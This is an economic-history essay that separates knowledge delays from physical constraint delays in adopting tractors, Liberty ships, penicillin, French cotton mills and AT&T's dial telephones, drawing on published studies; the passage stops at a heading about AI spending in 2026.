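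Manuelli and Seshadri measured how much tractors improved by comparing the prices and features of those sold between 1920 and 1955. Each of their 1,345 observations covered one model in one year. A tractor with rubber tyres, for example, sold for about 18 percent more than a similar one without them. They found that the average quality of a new tractor more than doubled over the period, while its real price rose only modestly.

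Wages also affected the choice between horses and tractors. Horses need a lot of labour, so they are a better bargain when wages are low. Real farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Manuelli and Seshadri also estimated that farmers could replace horses with tractors very easily. If the cost of tractor services rose by 1 percent relative to horse services, the ratio of tractor services to horse services that farmers used would fall by about 5.5 percent.

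Given actual prices and wages, the model closely matches the number of tractors over time, including the S shape of the curve. It is less accurate for horses, which disappear too quickly after 1940. Manuelli and Seshadri then reran the model with one change at a time. With wages fixed at their 1910 level, farmers in the model have about 30 percent fewer tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed at its 1910 level, the number is far too low in every decade, especially after 1940. Manuelli and Seshadri call wages the more important factor in their abstract, but quality seems to matter more in these experiments.

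The model's close fit is limited evidence for it, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its parameters to match the value of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960. Only the path between those years tests the model. They also adjusted farm productivity every year to make total output match the data, and they took wages and tractor quality as given. They show that farmers may have been sensible to wait for better tractors, but they don't explain why better tractors took so long to arrive.

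The main doubt about "quality" is that a single national measure hides a big difference between wheat and corn farms, as Gross (2017) argues in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*. The Fordson, Ford's popular tractor of 1917, was good at ploughing and at harvesting grain. But it was too low to pass over standing corn, which needs weeding between the rows as it grows. According to a 1922 study that Gross cites, tractors of this type could do 77 percent of the field work for common grains but only 38 percent for row crops. A corn farmer who bought one still needed his horses, which it could not replace "at any price".

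In 1925 International Harvester introduced the Farmall, a taller tractor with wheels that farmers could adjust to fit between the rows. Gross compared about a thousand Midwestern counties before and after designs like this became common. From 1925 to 1930, tractors spread faster in counties with more wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. The share of Iowa farms with a tractor rose from 29 percent in 1930 to 55 percent in 1940, which is hard to explain without the new design because farm wages had collapsed early in the decade.

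Gross's account is consistent with farmers having acted sensibly, but it shows that a particular improvement was missing and that companies could probably have made it sooner. The Farmall needed no new science. International Harvester had a project by 1919 to build such a tractor, but its executives voted in 1921 to stop funding it, and the project continued only because the company's president gave it special funding. Ford had no similar project. One Harvester engineer recalled that nobody in the industry had much idea how to start. If Ford had had the drawings in 1917, corn farmers might have had a useful tractor up to eight years earlier. Gross estimates that tractor adoption in the Midwest would have been 25.7 percent higher in 1930 if corn areas had kept pace with wheat areas.

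Other improvements would have been harder to introduce earlier. Rubber tyres, which Allis-Chalmers introduced in 1932, depended on what tyre makers could produce as well as on the tractor's design. Earlier designs also would not have changed farm wages. Even if the Farmall had been available in 1917, many farmers with cheap labour and healthy horses could still have done better by keeping their horses until wages rose in the 1940s.

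## Process engineering and the ramp-up of production

Once a design is worth buying, a manufacturer still has to make it in quantity. Process engineering is the work of making a product reliably, cheaply and at scale. The production ramp-up is the period in which a new plant's output rises from its first units to full volume.

A company with a working prototype has to put up or convert a building, order equipment and wait for it to arrive. Its engineers then install the machines, find out why they jam, and adjust them until they run for most of the day. They also work on the yield, which is the share of the plant's output that is good enough to sell. Roughly:

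saleable output = capacity × share of time running × yield

Suppose a new plant can make up to 1,000 radios a day. In its first month it runs half the time and 40 percent of the radios work, so it produces 200 good ones a day. A year later it runs 90 percent of the time and 90 percent of the radios work, so it produces 810. The building and machines are the same, so the fourfold increase came from learning. But the company couldn't start learning from the machines until it had them, and it can't make more than 1,000 radios a day without buying more machines.

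By the counterfactual test, the climb from 200 to 810 is a knowledge delay and the wait for builders and machines is a constraint delay. In real plants the two delays are harder to separate, because engineers often add equipment while they are still learning to use what they have.

### The learning curve

Economists usually describe a ramp-up with a learning curve, in which the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output is everything the producer has made so far. The formula is:

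c(N) = c₁ · N^(−b)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit, c(N) is the cost of the Nth, and b is the steepness of the curve. Doubling N multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b).

The pattern was easy to see in wartime aircraft factories. *The Experience Curve*, by BCG, the consulting firm that made the idea popular with managers, says labour per unit falls by about 10 to 15 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. At 15 percent, the exponent b is about 0.234. If the first aircraft takes 10,000 hours of work, the second takes 8,500, the fourth 7,225, the hundredth about 3,400 and the thousandth about 1,980.

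If knowledge explains the whole curve, a factory that started with everything it would have learned by the thousandth aircraft would build every aircraft in 1,980 hours. The first hundred would take 198,000 hours instead of about 438,000, so the same workforce would finish them in less than half the time. Over the first thousand aircraft, the saving would be only 23 percent, because the factory would have learned most of the lessons fairly early without the head start.

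The learning curve depends on how many units a factory has made, so the time it takes to move along it depends on how fast the factory can make them. At ten aircraft a month, going from the hundredth to the two-hundredth takes ten months, and the next doubling, which brings another 15 percent saving, takes twenty. A factory with twice the capacity takes half as long. A shortage of machines can therefore slow learning as well as output.

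All of this assumes that experience causes the fall in cost. Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, notes that this assumption matters a great deal for climate policy, since it implies that we can make renewable energy cheap by building more of it. But he also notes that the data could look much the same if experience had no effect on cost. If university research cuts cost by 7 percent a year, and cumulative output happens to double every two years, a graph will show cost falling by 13.5 percent with each doubling. Cheaper products also sell better, so the fall in cost may be causing the rise in output.

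### The Liberty ships

The Liberty ships were standard cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. They became a classic example of learning by doing because the hours of work per ship fell quickly as the yards built more of them. A common doubt about such examples is that falling costs may have led buyers to order more, but the government ordered more Liberty ships because of the war.

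But the yards were also getting more equipment. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used wartime records from the National Archives to work out how much the yards had invested in physical capital and how well they had built the ships. His estimates of the rate of learning changed when he added the investment figures, which means that without those figures, some of the gains from equipment are counted as gains from experience. He also found that part of the measured gain in productivity had come at the expense of quality.

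It doesn't take much investment to mislead a researcher. Suppose the hours per ship are A · N^(−b) · K^(−k), where K is the yard's equipment. Experience alone cuts hours by 8 percent per doubling of output. The yard also has 30 percent more equipment after each doubling, and k is 0.3, so the extra equipment cuts hours by about 7.6 percent. Together they cut hours by 15 percent. Anyone who counts only ships and hours will report a 15 percent learning curve, when roughly half of it is equipment. (These numbers are invented, and Thompson's own estimates depend on the yards' records.)

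If equipment accounted for half of the improvement, telling the yards on the first day everything they later learned would have saved correspondingly less, because somebody still had to make and install the equipment. Investment and learning can overlap, though. A yard may need to build several ships before its managers know which piece of equipment would help most, and in that case some of the investment resulted from learning.

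*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that the learning curve in chip factories came from deliberate efforts to raise yields and cut costs, and was not a by-product of making more chips. It also finds that some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only where they developed it, so they lose it when they move the process. This makes it harder to give a factory's engineers what they need to know on the first day.

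### Why designers didn't see the problems coming

Engineers would save time if they could find a factory's problems before building it. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) examines why they often can't, by tracing the faults in two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories. One machine used a laser to inspect the dots of solder paste on a circuit board, and the other was a robot arm that placed components on those dots.

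The firm had been using the inspection machine for 18 months and the robot for two years. In interviews, von Hippel and Tyre found 27 problems that had appeared after installation, were serious enough to fix, and had a known cause. Users or designers had known about five of them beforehand and left them for later. The other 22 were surprises, and factory staff noticed all of them first.

| Where the missing information was when engineers designed the machine | Surprise problems |
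|---|---|
| In the factory, but the designers didn't know it | 5 |
| In the designers' hands, but they didn't use it | 10 |
| Nowhere yet: the machine's users created it later | 5 |
| Nowhere yet: engineers working on other steps created it later | 2 |

One of the first five problems involved colour. The robot used a camera to find metal patterns on each board. The factory had sent the designers green sample boards, but some of the boards in the factory were light yellow, and the camera couldn't detect the patterns on them. Factory staff knew that the colour varied, but they didn't know that it mattered.

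The ten cases where the designers already had the information are more worrying for anyone who hopes to plan everything in advance. The robot's designers knew that the factory used solder paste, but they tested the robot with adhesive tape because using solder would have required expensive changes to meet hazardous-materials rules. Real dots of paste turned out to be firm enough to push a component sideways if its legs landed on the edge of a dot.

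Von Hippel and Tyre attribute these failures to the number of things that could go wrong. A circuit board has a colour, weight, thickness, flexibility and many other properties. Its colour mattered only once the designers chose to use a camera, and yellow became a problem only when they chose a particular camera and lighting. Each time they changed the design, they changed which facts they needed to check. Finding the few combinations that cause trouble takes little effort when the machine is running in the factory, because the machine stops working.

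In the remaining seven cases, the relevant information did not exist yet. The robot's operators discovered through use that they had to correct the positions of components very often and that the easiest way was an obscure command several layers down in a menu, so they asked for a more convenient one. In another case, engineers thinned the plastic film on the circuit boards to solve an unrelated problem, and the inspection machine's laser began to pass through the film and reflect off the metal underneath.

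So designers could in principle have foreseen 15 of the 22 surprises. Von Hippel and Tyre suggest several ways to catch more of them, such as more realistic tests, experienced engineers, wider safety margins and fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. All of these cost money. The designers of a nuclear power station pay for them because waiting for a failure would be too dangerous, while the designers of a robot for placing components may sensibly install it and see what goes wrong.

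The study covers only one company and two machines, and it leaves out every problem that the designers caught in the laboratory, so it doesn't show what share of all problems people can foresee. It also counts problems without measuring the delay they caused. Most of the mismatches present from the start were discovered within a month of installation, so foreseeing them would have spared the company some repairs but perhaps not much delay.

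In *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, Tyre and von Hippel (1997) argue that engineers learn different things in a laboratory and a factory partly because each setting has its own clues about what is wrong and exposes them to different ideas. Even a good description of the factory may leave out what engineers in the laboratory need if nobody knows which details matter.

### Learning before doing

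Whether engineers can work out a process in advance also depends on how good the science is. In *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, Pisano (1994) compared 23 projects in which pharmaceutical companies developed manufacturing processes, some for traditional drugs made by chemical reactions and others for biotechnology drugs. He examined whether companies finished sooner when they relied more on laboratory experiments, which he called "learning before doing", as opposed to learning in the factory.

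Pisano found that more emphasis on laboratory work was associated with faster development of the chemical drugs, but it didn't seem to shorten development of the biotechnology drugs. His explanation is that chemists understand their reactions well enough to predict a good deal about factory production from laboratory experiments, whereas biotechnology was then closer to an art. Living cells are complicated, and small changes in their surroundings can affect what they produce.

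Twenty-three projects is a small sample, especially when split in two, and companies that did more laboratory work may have differed in other ways. Failing to find an effect in a few biotechnology projects also isn't strong evidence that there was none. But the explanation is plausible, and it implies that better science can move learning from the factory to the laboratory, where mistakes are cheaper. Biotechnologists have since had three decades to improve their science, so Pisano's contrast may now be weaker.

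### Penicillin

Penicillin is an unusually good case for separating the two kinds of delay, because researchers had a drug that worked but could make very little of it. Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but he and others failed to purify the substance responsible. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford began serious work on the problem in 1939. They grew the mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns, and needed up to 500 litres of fluid a week for their experiments.

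Albert Alexander, a policeman dying of an infected scratch, received penicillin on 12 February 1941. He improved remarkably within days, but then the supply ran out and he died, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. American pharmacies could sell the drug without restrictions from 15 March 1945, so the scale-up took just over four years.

British industry was too busy with the war to take on large-scale penicillin production, so Florey and the biochemist Norman Heatley went to America. They reached the Department of Agriculture's laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, on 14 July 1941. Work started the next day, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin Opening the Era of Antibiotics*.

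The quickest gains came from changing what the mould ate. Within weeks, Andrew Moyer at Peoria raised the yield by replacing one sugar with another. He then added corn-steep liquor, a waste product of making cornstarch, and the yield rose tenfold. This was partly luck, because the laboratory had been looking for a use for the liquor and tried it in nearly all of its fermentation work.

The mould itself was a harder problem. At Oxford it grew on the surface of the liquid, so making more penicillin meant filling more shallow vessels. The British company Boots grew it in milk bottles that filled an incubator. Growing the mould throughout a deep tank would have been far more efficient, but Florey's strain produced only traces of penicillin that way.

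The Peoria staff therefore tested other strains. *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports that Charles Thom, the department's leading expert on moulds, had 1,000 strains in his collection and found only one other that made the drug. A worldwide search followed, and the best strain, from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market, made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Other laboratories improved it by exposing it to X-rays and ultraviolet light and keeping the most productive mutants. *Structural Variation among Wild and Industrial Strains of Penicillium chrysogenum* reports that even the cantaloupe strain produced little penicillin compared with its descendants.

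Large tanks then caused a new problem. The mould needs air, but bubbling air through corn-steep liquor made the liquor foam badly until the drug company Squibb found a chemical that stopped it. This resembles the yellow circuit boards in that foaming mattered only because engineers had chosen both that liquid and that way of supplying air.

The cooling problem was easier to predict. A one-litre flask loses heat easily through its sides. A 10,000-gallon tank of the same shape holds about 38,000 times as much liquid but has only about 1,100 times the surface, so each litre has roughly one thirty-fourth as much surface to lose heat through. Any engineer could have calculated this in 1941, although designing the cooling system still took effort.

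Finally, penicillin is unstable, and companies could lose up to two-thirds of it during purification. Avoiding a loss that large would triple the amount of finished drug without more tanks. Companies got the best results by freeze-drying the penicillin under vacuum.

Before the penicillin project began, Pfizer, an American chemical company, already knew how to grow a different mould in deep tanks, an important part of what large-scale penicillin production would require. In *Pfizer's Penicillin Pioneers*, Flavell-While describes how Jasper Kane and Alexander Finlay had learned to bubble air through a stirred tank to make citric acid.

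But Pfizer was short of tanks and couldn't easily buy more because of the war, so making penicillin in deep tanks meant taking some away from profitable products. John Smith, who ran the factory, complained that the mould was "as temperamental as an opera singer". He also worried that somebody would find a cheaper way to make penicillin after Pfizer had spent millions.

Pfizer went ahead anyway and bought an old ice factory in Brooklyn. John McKeen, a chemical engineer, searched the surrounding states for second-hand boilers and other equipment. His staff worked sixteen hours a day, seven days a week, and had fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks ready in four months instead of the planned six.

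Flavell-While says the tanks started on 1 March 1943, whereas the American Chemical Society gives 1 March 1944. The later date is more likely because Flavell-While also says that Pfizer bought the building in early 1943, and a start that March would have left less than four months to convert it. The later date also fits the rise in American output, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945.

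| Obstacle | What overcame it | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Low yield from the original broth | A different sugar and corn-steep liquor | Knowledge |
| A strain that made only traces in deep tanks | Searching for better strains, then creating mutants | Knowledge |
| Foam and heat in large tanks | An anti-foaming agent, new cooling and stirring systems | Knowledge, then equipment |
| Heavy losses in purification | Low temperatures and freeze-drying | Knowledge, then equipment |
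| A shortage of tanks, boilers and materials | Second-hand equipment and government priority | Constraint |
| No factory | Four months of building work | Constraint |
| Reluctance to invest | Results from Peoria and from patients, and government support | Both |

Companies' reluctance was both a knowledge delay and a physical delay. Some of it came from the fear that chemists would soon learn to make penicillin without mould, which would have made the tanks worthless. Knowing that this wouldn't happen soon would have removed that fear, but the companies would still have had to pay for the tanks.

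Suppose that Florey had arrived in Peoria with the best mutant, the right broth, the anti-foaming agent and a good method of purification. Doctors would still have wanted to try the drug on more than a handful of patients (in America they had treated only eleven by June 1942), and companies would have needed equipment and several months to build. I would guess that large-scale production could have started about a year after he arrived.

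 It actually started after nearly 32 months, which would make the knowledge delay about 20 months and the constraint delay about 12.

The physical and knowledge delays were both probably short by normal standards. The government's War Production Board considered more than 175 companies, chose 21, and gave them priority for building materials. In peacetime, Pfizer might have taken much longer to fill an ice factory with tanks. The research also had unusual support, with hundreds of scientists working on it. Nobody had made a comparable effort in the eleven years between Fleming's discovery and the work at Oxford. Those years were lost mainly because people didn't know how to purify penicillin or how valuable it would be.

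Knowledge also reduced how much had to be built. Time's *Science* section reported a claim by Robert Coghill, who led the Peoria work, that his laboratory's methods had made production 150 times faster. The industry had spent $20 million on plants. If the cost of a plant rises in proportion to the size of its tanks, the same output by the old methods would have required $3 billion. This calculation is crude, but it shows why knowledge delays and physical delays are hard to add up separately, because a better mould reduces the number of tanks needed.

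### Simulated plants and automated laboratories

Computer models and robots could let engineers do more of this learning before they build. Evidence from recent industrial practice is limited, and some of it gives reason for caution. In *What Engineers Can Expect from the Pilot Plant Design, Construction and Operation* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2025), an engineer describes a project to extract a valuable element from material that a plant was treating as waste. All laboratory work showed that the process was feasible and would be profitable.

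The company then built a pilot plant, a small version of the factory used to find faults. The process was too unreliable and needed major redesigns. The revised version worked, but it was so expensive that the company abandoned the project. This is one engineer's account, with details omitted for commercial reasons, but it shows that better knowledge doesn't always bring a product to market sooner. A perfect simulation would have shown that a working process would be too expensive, so the company could have abandoned the project without paying for a pilot plant.

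Supporters of "digital twins", computer models that represent a plant as it runs, hope to catch such problems earlier. Chemical Processing's *Pilot Plants Are Getting Smarter and Smaller* says that engineers can use them to find bottlenecks before construction, test different operating conditions and shorten pilot trials. These uses are reasonable, but listing them doesn't show how much time anyone saved. A simulation also contains only what its designers thought to include, so a model of the circuit boards based on the factory's samples would have contained only green boards.

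How much of a plant engineers need to test depends on the process. *The Lost Art of Technology Innovation in the Process Industry*, by IPA, a consultancy that advises on large industrial projects, describes a range from testing a single new step to building a complete small-scale copy of the factory. A good model might let a company choose the cheaper end of that range more often, but the company would risk finding the remaining problems in a full-size plant, where they cost far more to fix.

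Automated laboratories, in which robots carry out the experiments, are limited instead, in biology, by the time that organisms take to grow. Suppose that improving a mould takes ten rounds of mutation and selection. In each round, the mould needs a week to grow and scientists need two weeks to prepare and test the samples. The whole search takes 210 days. If a robot cuts the two weeks to one day, the search takes 80 days. Even an infinitely fast robot would save only ten more days, because the mould would still need 70 days to grow.

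A robot that tested many more strains at once might need fewer rounds. An AI that could predict the best mutation might need only one round, to check the prediction. That saving would come from knowing more about the mould, the kind of knowledge Pisano's biotechnology companies seem to have lacked.

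## Learning how to reorganise work around a new machine

A company can own a good, working machine and still get little out of it, because the company's building, staff, pay and prices suit the old way of working. The company lacks complementary knowledge, which is whatever people must learn besides the invention itself to profit from it. Some of this knowledge is ordinary engineering, such as where to put the machines, and some is about people, such as how to pay workers or what customers will put up with.

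The time spent learning how to reorganise work around a new machine is all knowledge delay by the counterfactual test. Economists often use this delay to explain the slow effects of computers and of electricity, which led factories to change their layout, but they rarely have data from companies that are still learning. French cotton mills and American telephone exchanges are two of the exceptions.

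### French cotton mills

Until the late eighteenth century, cotton spinners mostly worked at home, making one thread at a time on a wheel. In the 1760s and 1770s, British inventors built three machines that spun many threads at once: the spinning jenny, the water frame and the mule. The first jenny tripled what a worker could produce. But the machines were complicated and expensive, and they usually needed water power. Owners therefore wanted to supervise the workers in one building, so someone also had to invent the cotton mill.

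Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2024), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, studied how French mill owners learned to reorganise work around new machines. France is a useful case because its workshops were already building the machines from British designs, but few people there knew how to run a mill. Of 148 early mill owners, 62.5 percent had been traders, bankers or commercial employees. They had limited means of learning from Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and had no manuals of good practice until the 1830s.

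The French government sent detailed questionnaires to cotton mills, ironworks and paper mills around 1800, and took a census of manufacturing in 1839–47. Juhász and colleagues used these records to calculate each plant's revenue per worker, adjusted for inflation.

| Industry | Year of early survey | Plants in early survey | Plants in later census | Rise in revenue per worker by 1840 (percent) | Early plants that survived (percent) |
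|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning | 1806 | 340 | 528 | 82 | 5 |
| Metallurgy | 1811 | 470 | 896 | 68 | 38 |
| Paper | 1794 | 520 | 347 | 33 | 12 |

Iron and paper makers are the comparison group. They also adopted new British technology in this period, but they had worked in plants for centuries, so they could fit it into their existing buildings and routines. If cotton mills improved in a way that the other two industries didn't, the need to reorganise is a likely reason.

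The average rise is not what sets cotton apart. The surveys cover periods of different lengths, and per year cotton improved by 2.42 percent, hardly more than metallurgy at 2.35 percent. (These percentages are differences in logarithms, which understate large increases. In ordinary terms, revenue per worker in a typical cotton mill rose about 2.3 times over the 34 years.)

Among cotton mills, productivity rose much faster near the bottom of the range than near the top, while in the comparison industries good and bad plants improved at roughly similar rates. In 1806, a cotton mill at the 90th percentile earned 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2, because productivity had risen by 3.9 percent a year at the 10th percentile and only 1.0 percent at the 90th.

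By a crude estimate, if all cotton mills had improved only as fast as those near the top, the rise over 34 years would have been about 34 percent instead of 82. The other 48 points, nearly three-fifths of the total, came from the narrowing gap between those mills and the rest. Most of the bad mills shut rather than improved, and new owners opened better ones.

### Floors and walls

Mills could have performed badly for many reasons, including worn machines or a poor location. Their buildings are the best evidence that the owners were still learning how to lay out a mill.

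A cotton mill could turn out badly if its owner got just one part of the design wrong. Cotton passed through a series of machines, and each had to keep pace with the next. The building had to be wide enough for one worker to operate two spinning mules in turn. Shafts and gears had to carry power to every floor, the walls had to withstand the shaking, and daylight had to reach the spindles. Cotton dust also burns easily, which made tall mills dangerous.

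Juhász and colleagues compared the dimensions of 59 French mills. Those founded before 1820 ranged from square to about ten times as long as they were wide, and had between zero and seven floors (presumably not counting the ground floor). Later mills mostly had about three floors and were about twice as long as they were wide.

Early mills close to these proportions were also more likely to survive until the census, with the best chances at about 3.7 floors and a score of 0.5, which suggests that owners weren't just following a fashion. The sample is small, with 29 dated mills on each side of 1820, and it probably contains too many large, successful ones. Juhász and colleagues argue that including the missing failures would have made the early buildings look even more varied.

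Productivity differences between older and younger mills also suggest that owners were learning about layout. In 1806 the younger half of the mills were 58 percent more productive than the older half, and the gap stayed about as large after allowing for the type of machine, the number of workers and spindles per worker. If the main difficulty had been learning to run the machines, the oldest mills should have been ahead, because their workers had the most practice. By 1840 the younger mills no longer had a productivity advantage.

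In 1806, mills also did better if they were close to one of the most productive mills in the country, probably because neighbours copied each other or hired the same people. In Toulouse, for example, English engineers came to build one cotton mill and then went to work for other local owners. The effect had mostly gone by 1840.

A bad mill layout was hard to correct. An owner who learned the right proportions in 1815 still had the walls he had built in 1805. Of the places with a single cotton mill in 1806, only 13 percent still had one in the 1840s, compared with 52.5 percent for ironworks, so other spinners seldom took over the old buildings. The lack of knowledge had become a physical constraint, and knowing the right layout was worth much more before a mill was built than afterwards.

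There is less direct evidence about how owners learned to manage people. Merchants had paid home spinners by the piece. In a mill, the speed of the whole line determined how much each person produced, so piece rates made less sense, but hourly pay gave workers little reason to hurry. Some owners paid teams and others hired families. Around 1830, British mills settled on efficiency wages, wages high enough that workers don't want to risk losing the job. The historian Michael Huberman estimates that good labour management took two generations to develop.

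The French surveys don't record how mills paid or supervised their workers. Juhász and colleagues use strikes as a substitute measure and find them about 30 percent more common in textiles than in the comparison industries, though they admit strikes have other causes. They also checked whether war, trade barriers or the closure of tiny workshops could explain the disappearance of the worst mills, and the pattern remained. They have therefore shown fairly well that owners had to learn how to organise a mill, but not how much of the gain came from better buildings and how much from better management.

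### Replacing the telephone operator

Early telephones had no dial, so callers told an operator whom they wanted to speak to, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine to make these connections. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island off California, in 1978.

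Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, asked why AT&T took so long to adopt automatic switches. Several common explanations for slow adoption don't apply, because the company had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and was testing the switches in the early 1900s. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that the thirty-year delay before 1919 had different causes from the 59-year delay after it.

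Before 1919, a large part of the problem was that operators did much more than connect calls. They timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped when something went wrong. They also took messages, made wake-up calls, called the police and tried to find people around town (Price, 2019, *Goodbye, Operator*). AT&T had to decide who or what would do the essential parts of this work.

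Dial service also needed new handsets, directories and staff. It replaced wages with expensive equipment, which changed AT&T's costs, but the company couldn't change its prices without permission from regulators. In a city with several exchanges, callers had asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and nobody could dial a name. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the name.

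Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a company might reject a machine that does its own job well. In the model, each of the company's activities, such as billing, depends on switching. The cost of activity i is:

g(i) = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β·m

Here γ₀ is 1 if switching is automatic and 0 if it is manual, and γᵢ is defined the same way for the activity. Automating both saves α. The term m is 1 if switching and the activity use the same method and 0 otherwise, so β is the benefit of using the same method for both.

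If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, each activity costs 0.85 when everything is manual. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 0.90, so the company would lose money even if the switches were free. Automating everything lowers the cost to 0.65. In general, automating only the switching can't pay when β is larger than half of α.

This explains how the delay could have happened, but Feigenbaum and Gross don't estimate β for AT&T. Their evidence that the rest of the business changed comes from company records and the census. They searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates when cities changed to dial service, then compared telephone employment before and after. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30 percent, while the companies took on more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers.

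The need to reorganize explains only part of the delay in the first thirty years, because the switches also had to improve. In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found that they didn't save much money or improve the service. They took about another decade of work to match the operators' speed and accuracy, and in 1917 AT&T began to recommend them for large cities. Feigenbaum and Gross don't say how many years AT&T would have saved with the same switches if it had known from the start how to reorganize.

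AT&T could have learned some of this from its competitors. Independent companies had offered automatic service since 1892, and by 1910 about 300,000 of more than 11 million American subscribers had it. AT&T's engineers studied several of these systems in 1904. Customers could evidently learn to dial, although most subscribers with automatic service lived in small towns, where a company didn't have to link many exchanges.

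Price thinks the rise in wages during and after the First World War was probably the main reason AT&T changed its mind. Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that cities automated sooner where more young women had jobs, a rough measure of how hard operators were to hire. Both could be right, because a national rise in wages could have persuaded head office to automate without affecting which cities automated first. If Price is right, part of the first delay was economic, and knowing how to reorganise work would not have removed that part.

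### Why small exchanges waited

After 1919, AT&T developed a standard routine for converting an exchange to dial service. It installed the equipment, handed out handsets and directories, taught customers to dial, hired temporary operators and then connected the wires. Dial service covered 32 percent of the company's system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. AT&T left the remaining exchanges until later mainly because they were small.

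An exchange with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections. That is 499,500 for a town with 1,000 subscribers and about 50 million for a city with 10,000. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual switching rises with the number of possible connections, because operators in a big city need more switchboards and have to pass calls between them.

If automatic switching saves a tenth of a cent a year for each possible connection, it saves the town about $500 and the city about $50,000. If the equipment costs $2 a year per subscriber, the town would pay $2,000 and lose money, while the city would pay $20,000 and come out $30,000 ahead. The town should wait until the equipment costs 50 cents per subscriber. (These prices are invented.)

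Larger cities generally adopted dial service earlier, which fits this explanation. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities had at least some dial service, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest. Santa Catalina Island had only about 2,000 people when it finally switched to dial.

The independents seem to contradict this, since they had automated small towns first. But village exchanges couldn't easily afford an operator at night, which gave them a different reason to automate. Price also reports that early automatic switches, like operators, cost more per customer as a network grew. So small size was not always a barrier. Whether automation paid depended on how good the switches were and what service the town would otherwise have had.

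AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which may have made it slow. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 and Australia from 1912 to 1991, under different regulations. This only partly answers the objection, because state-owned postal organizations ran the telephones in both countries and may not have faced much competition either.

Economic constraints seem to explain most of the second delay. Advice on how to reorganize would have done little for a small exchange after 1919, but a design for a much cheaper switch could have helped.

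### Which lessons were about people

An engineer could have worked out some of what the mills and AT&T learned from drawings, measurements and calculations. Other lessons depended on what workers, customers, managers or officials would do. Most problems had some of each:

| Problem | What an engineer could work out | What depended on people |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of a cotton mill | Gearing, strength of walls, light, fire risk | How a spinner moves between two mules |
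| Pay in a cotton mill | How much one absent worker holds up the line | What pay makes people work steadily |
| Automatic switches | Speed, accuracy, links to manual exchanges | Very little |
| Telephone numbers | A code with enough combinations | What callers can remember and will accept |
| Billing and prices | How to time calls, what the equipment costs | What regulators will approve |
| Staffing | How many operators the switches replace | How to keep operators whose jobs are about to end |
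| Dialling | How the dial works | How to teach customers, and what to do if they refuse |

The middle column lists what an AI without models of humans might supply, and it includes much of what held people back. The strongest evidence from France is about buildings, for example, and AT&T spent decades improving its switches. But an item in the right-hand column could still stop a project, since even a perfect switch was useless to a customer who wouldn't dial.

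Many of the facts about people were fairly easy to discover. AT&T could find out whether customers would dial their own calls by letting some of them try, and a mill owner could watch a spinner at work. An engineer with those facts could do much of the remaining design. Finding good ways to pay workers was harder, because the owner had to wait to see how they responded to each new scheme.

Builders kept copying the layout of the mills of Richard Arkwright, an early British cotton manufacturer, even though people knew that mills modelled on his had poor ventilation.

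### Machines that fit the old arrangements

Some inventions need very little reorganization. Feigenbaum and Gross borrow a distinction from the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who call a technology a "point solution" if it can replace one step without changing the rest, and a "system solution" if it brings benefits only after the user redesigns the work around it.

Hybrid corn was a point solution, because farmers could plant it without changing much else. Vaccines and antibiotics were also point solutions, and they spread quickly in the mid-twentieth century without big changes in medical practice. When French paper mills adopted the Fourdrinier machine, which mechanized the forming of paper, owners typically rebuilt two sections of the mill to make room for it and kept their other buildings. Ironworks that switched from charcoal to coal could modify their furnaces.

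Some machines are most useful when the work around them changes too. A shop could install a barcode scanner at the till, but to get the full benefit it also needed inventory software, trained staff and suppliers who printed codes on their packages. When the American tax authority adopted computers in the 1960s, it had to introduce a new system of taxpayer identification and move work from local branches to central offices.

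A point solution, which can be adopted without reorganising work, can still take a long time to have an impact. Iowa's farmers waited 25 years for good hybrid seed, then adopted it within a few years. Avoiding reorganisation shortens only the delay after a good version exists.

Better design can also reduce how much of a system has to change, as with the lamp that fits existing sockets. AT&T put letters on the telephone dial, which let customers keep using the exchange names they knew. Its engineers also developed partly mechanical switchboards that connected automatic exchanges to manual ones, so the company could convert one exchange at a time.

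### Spending on AI in 2026

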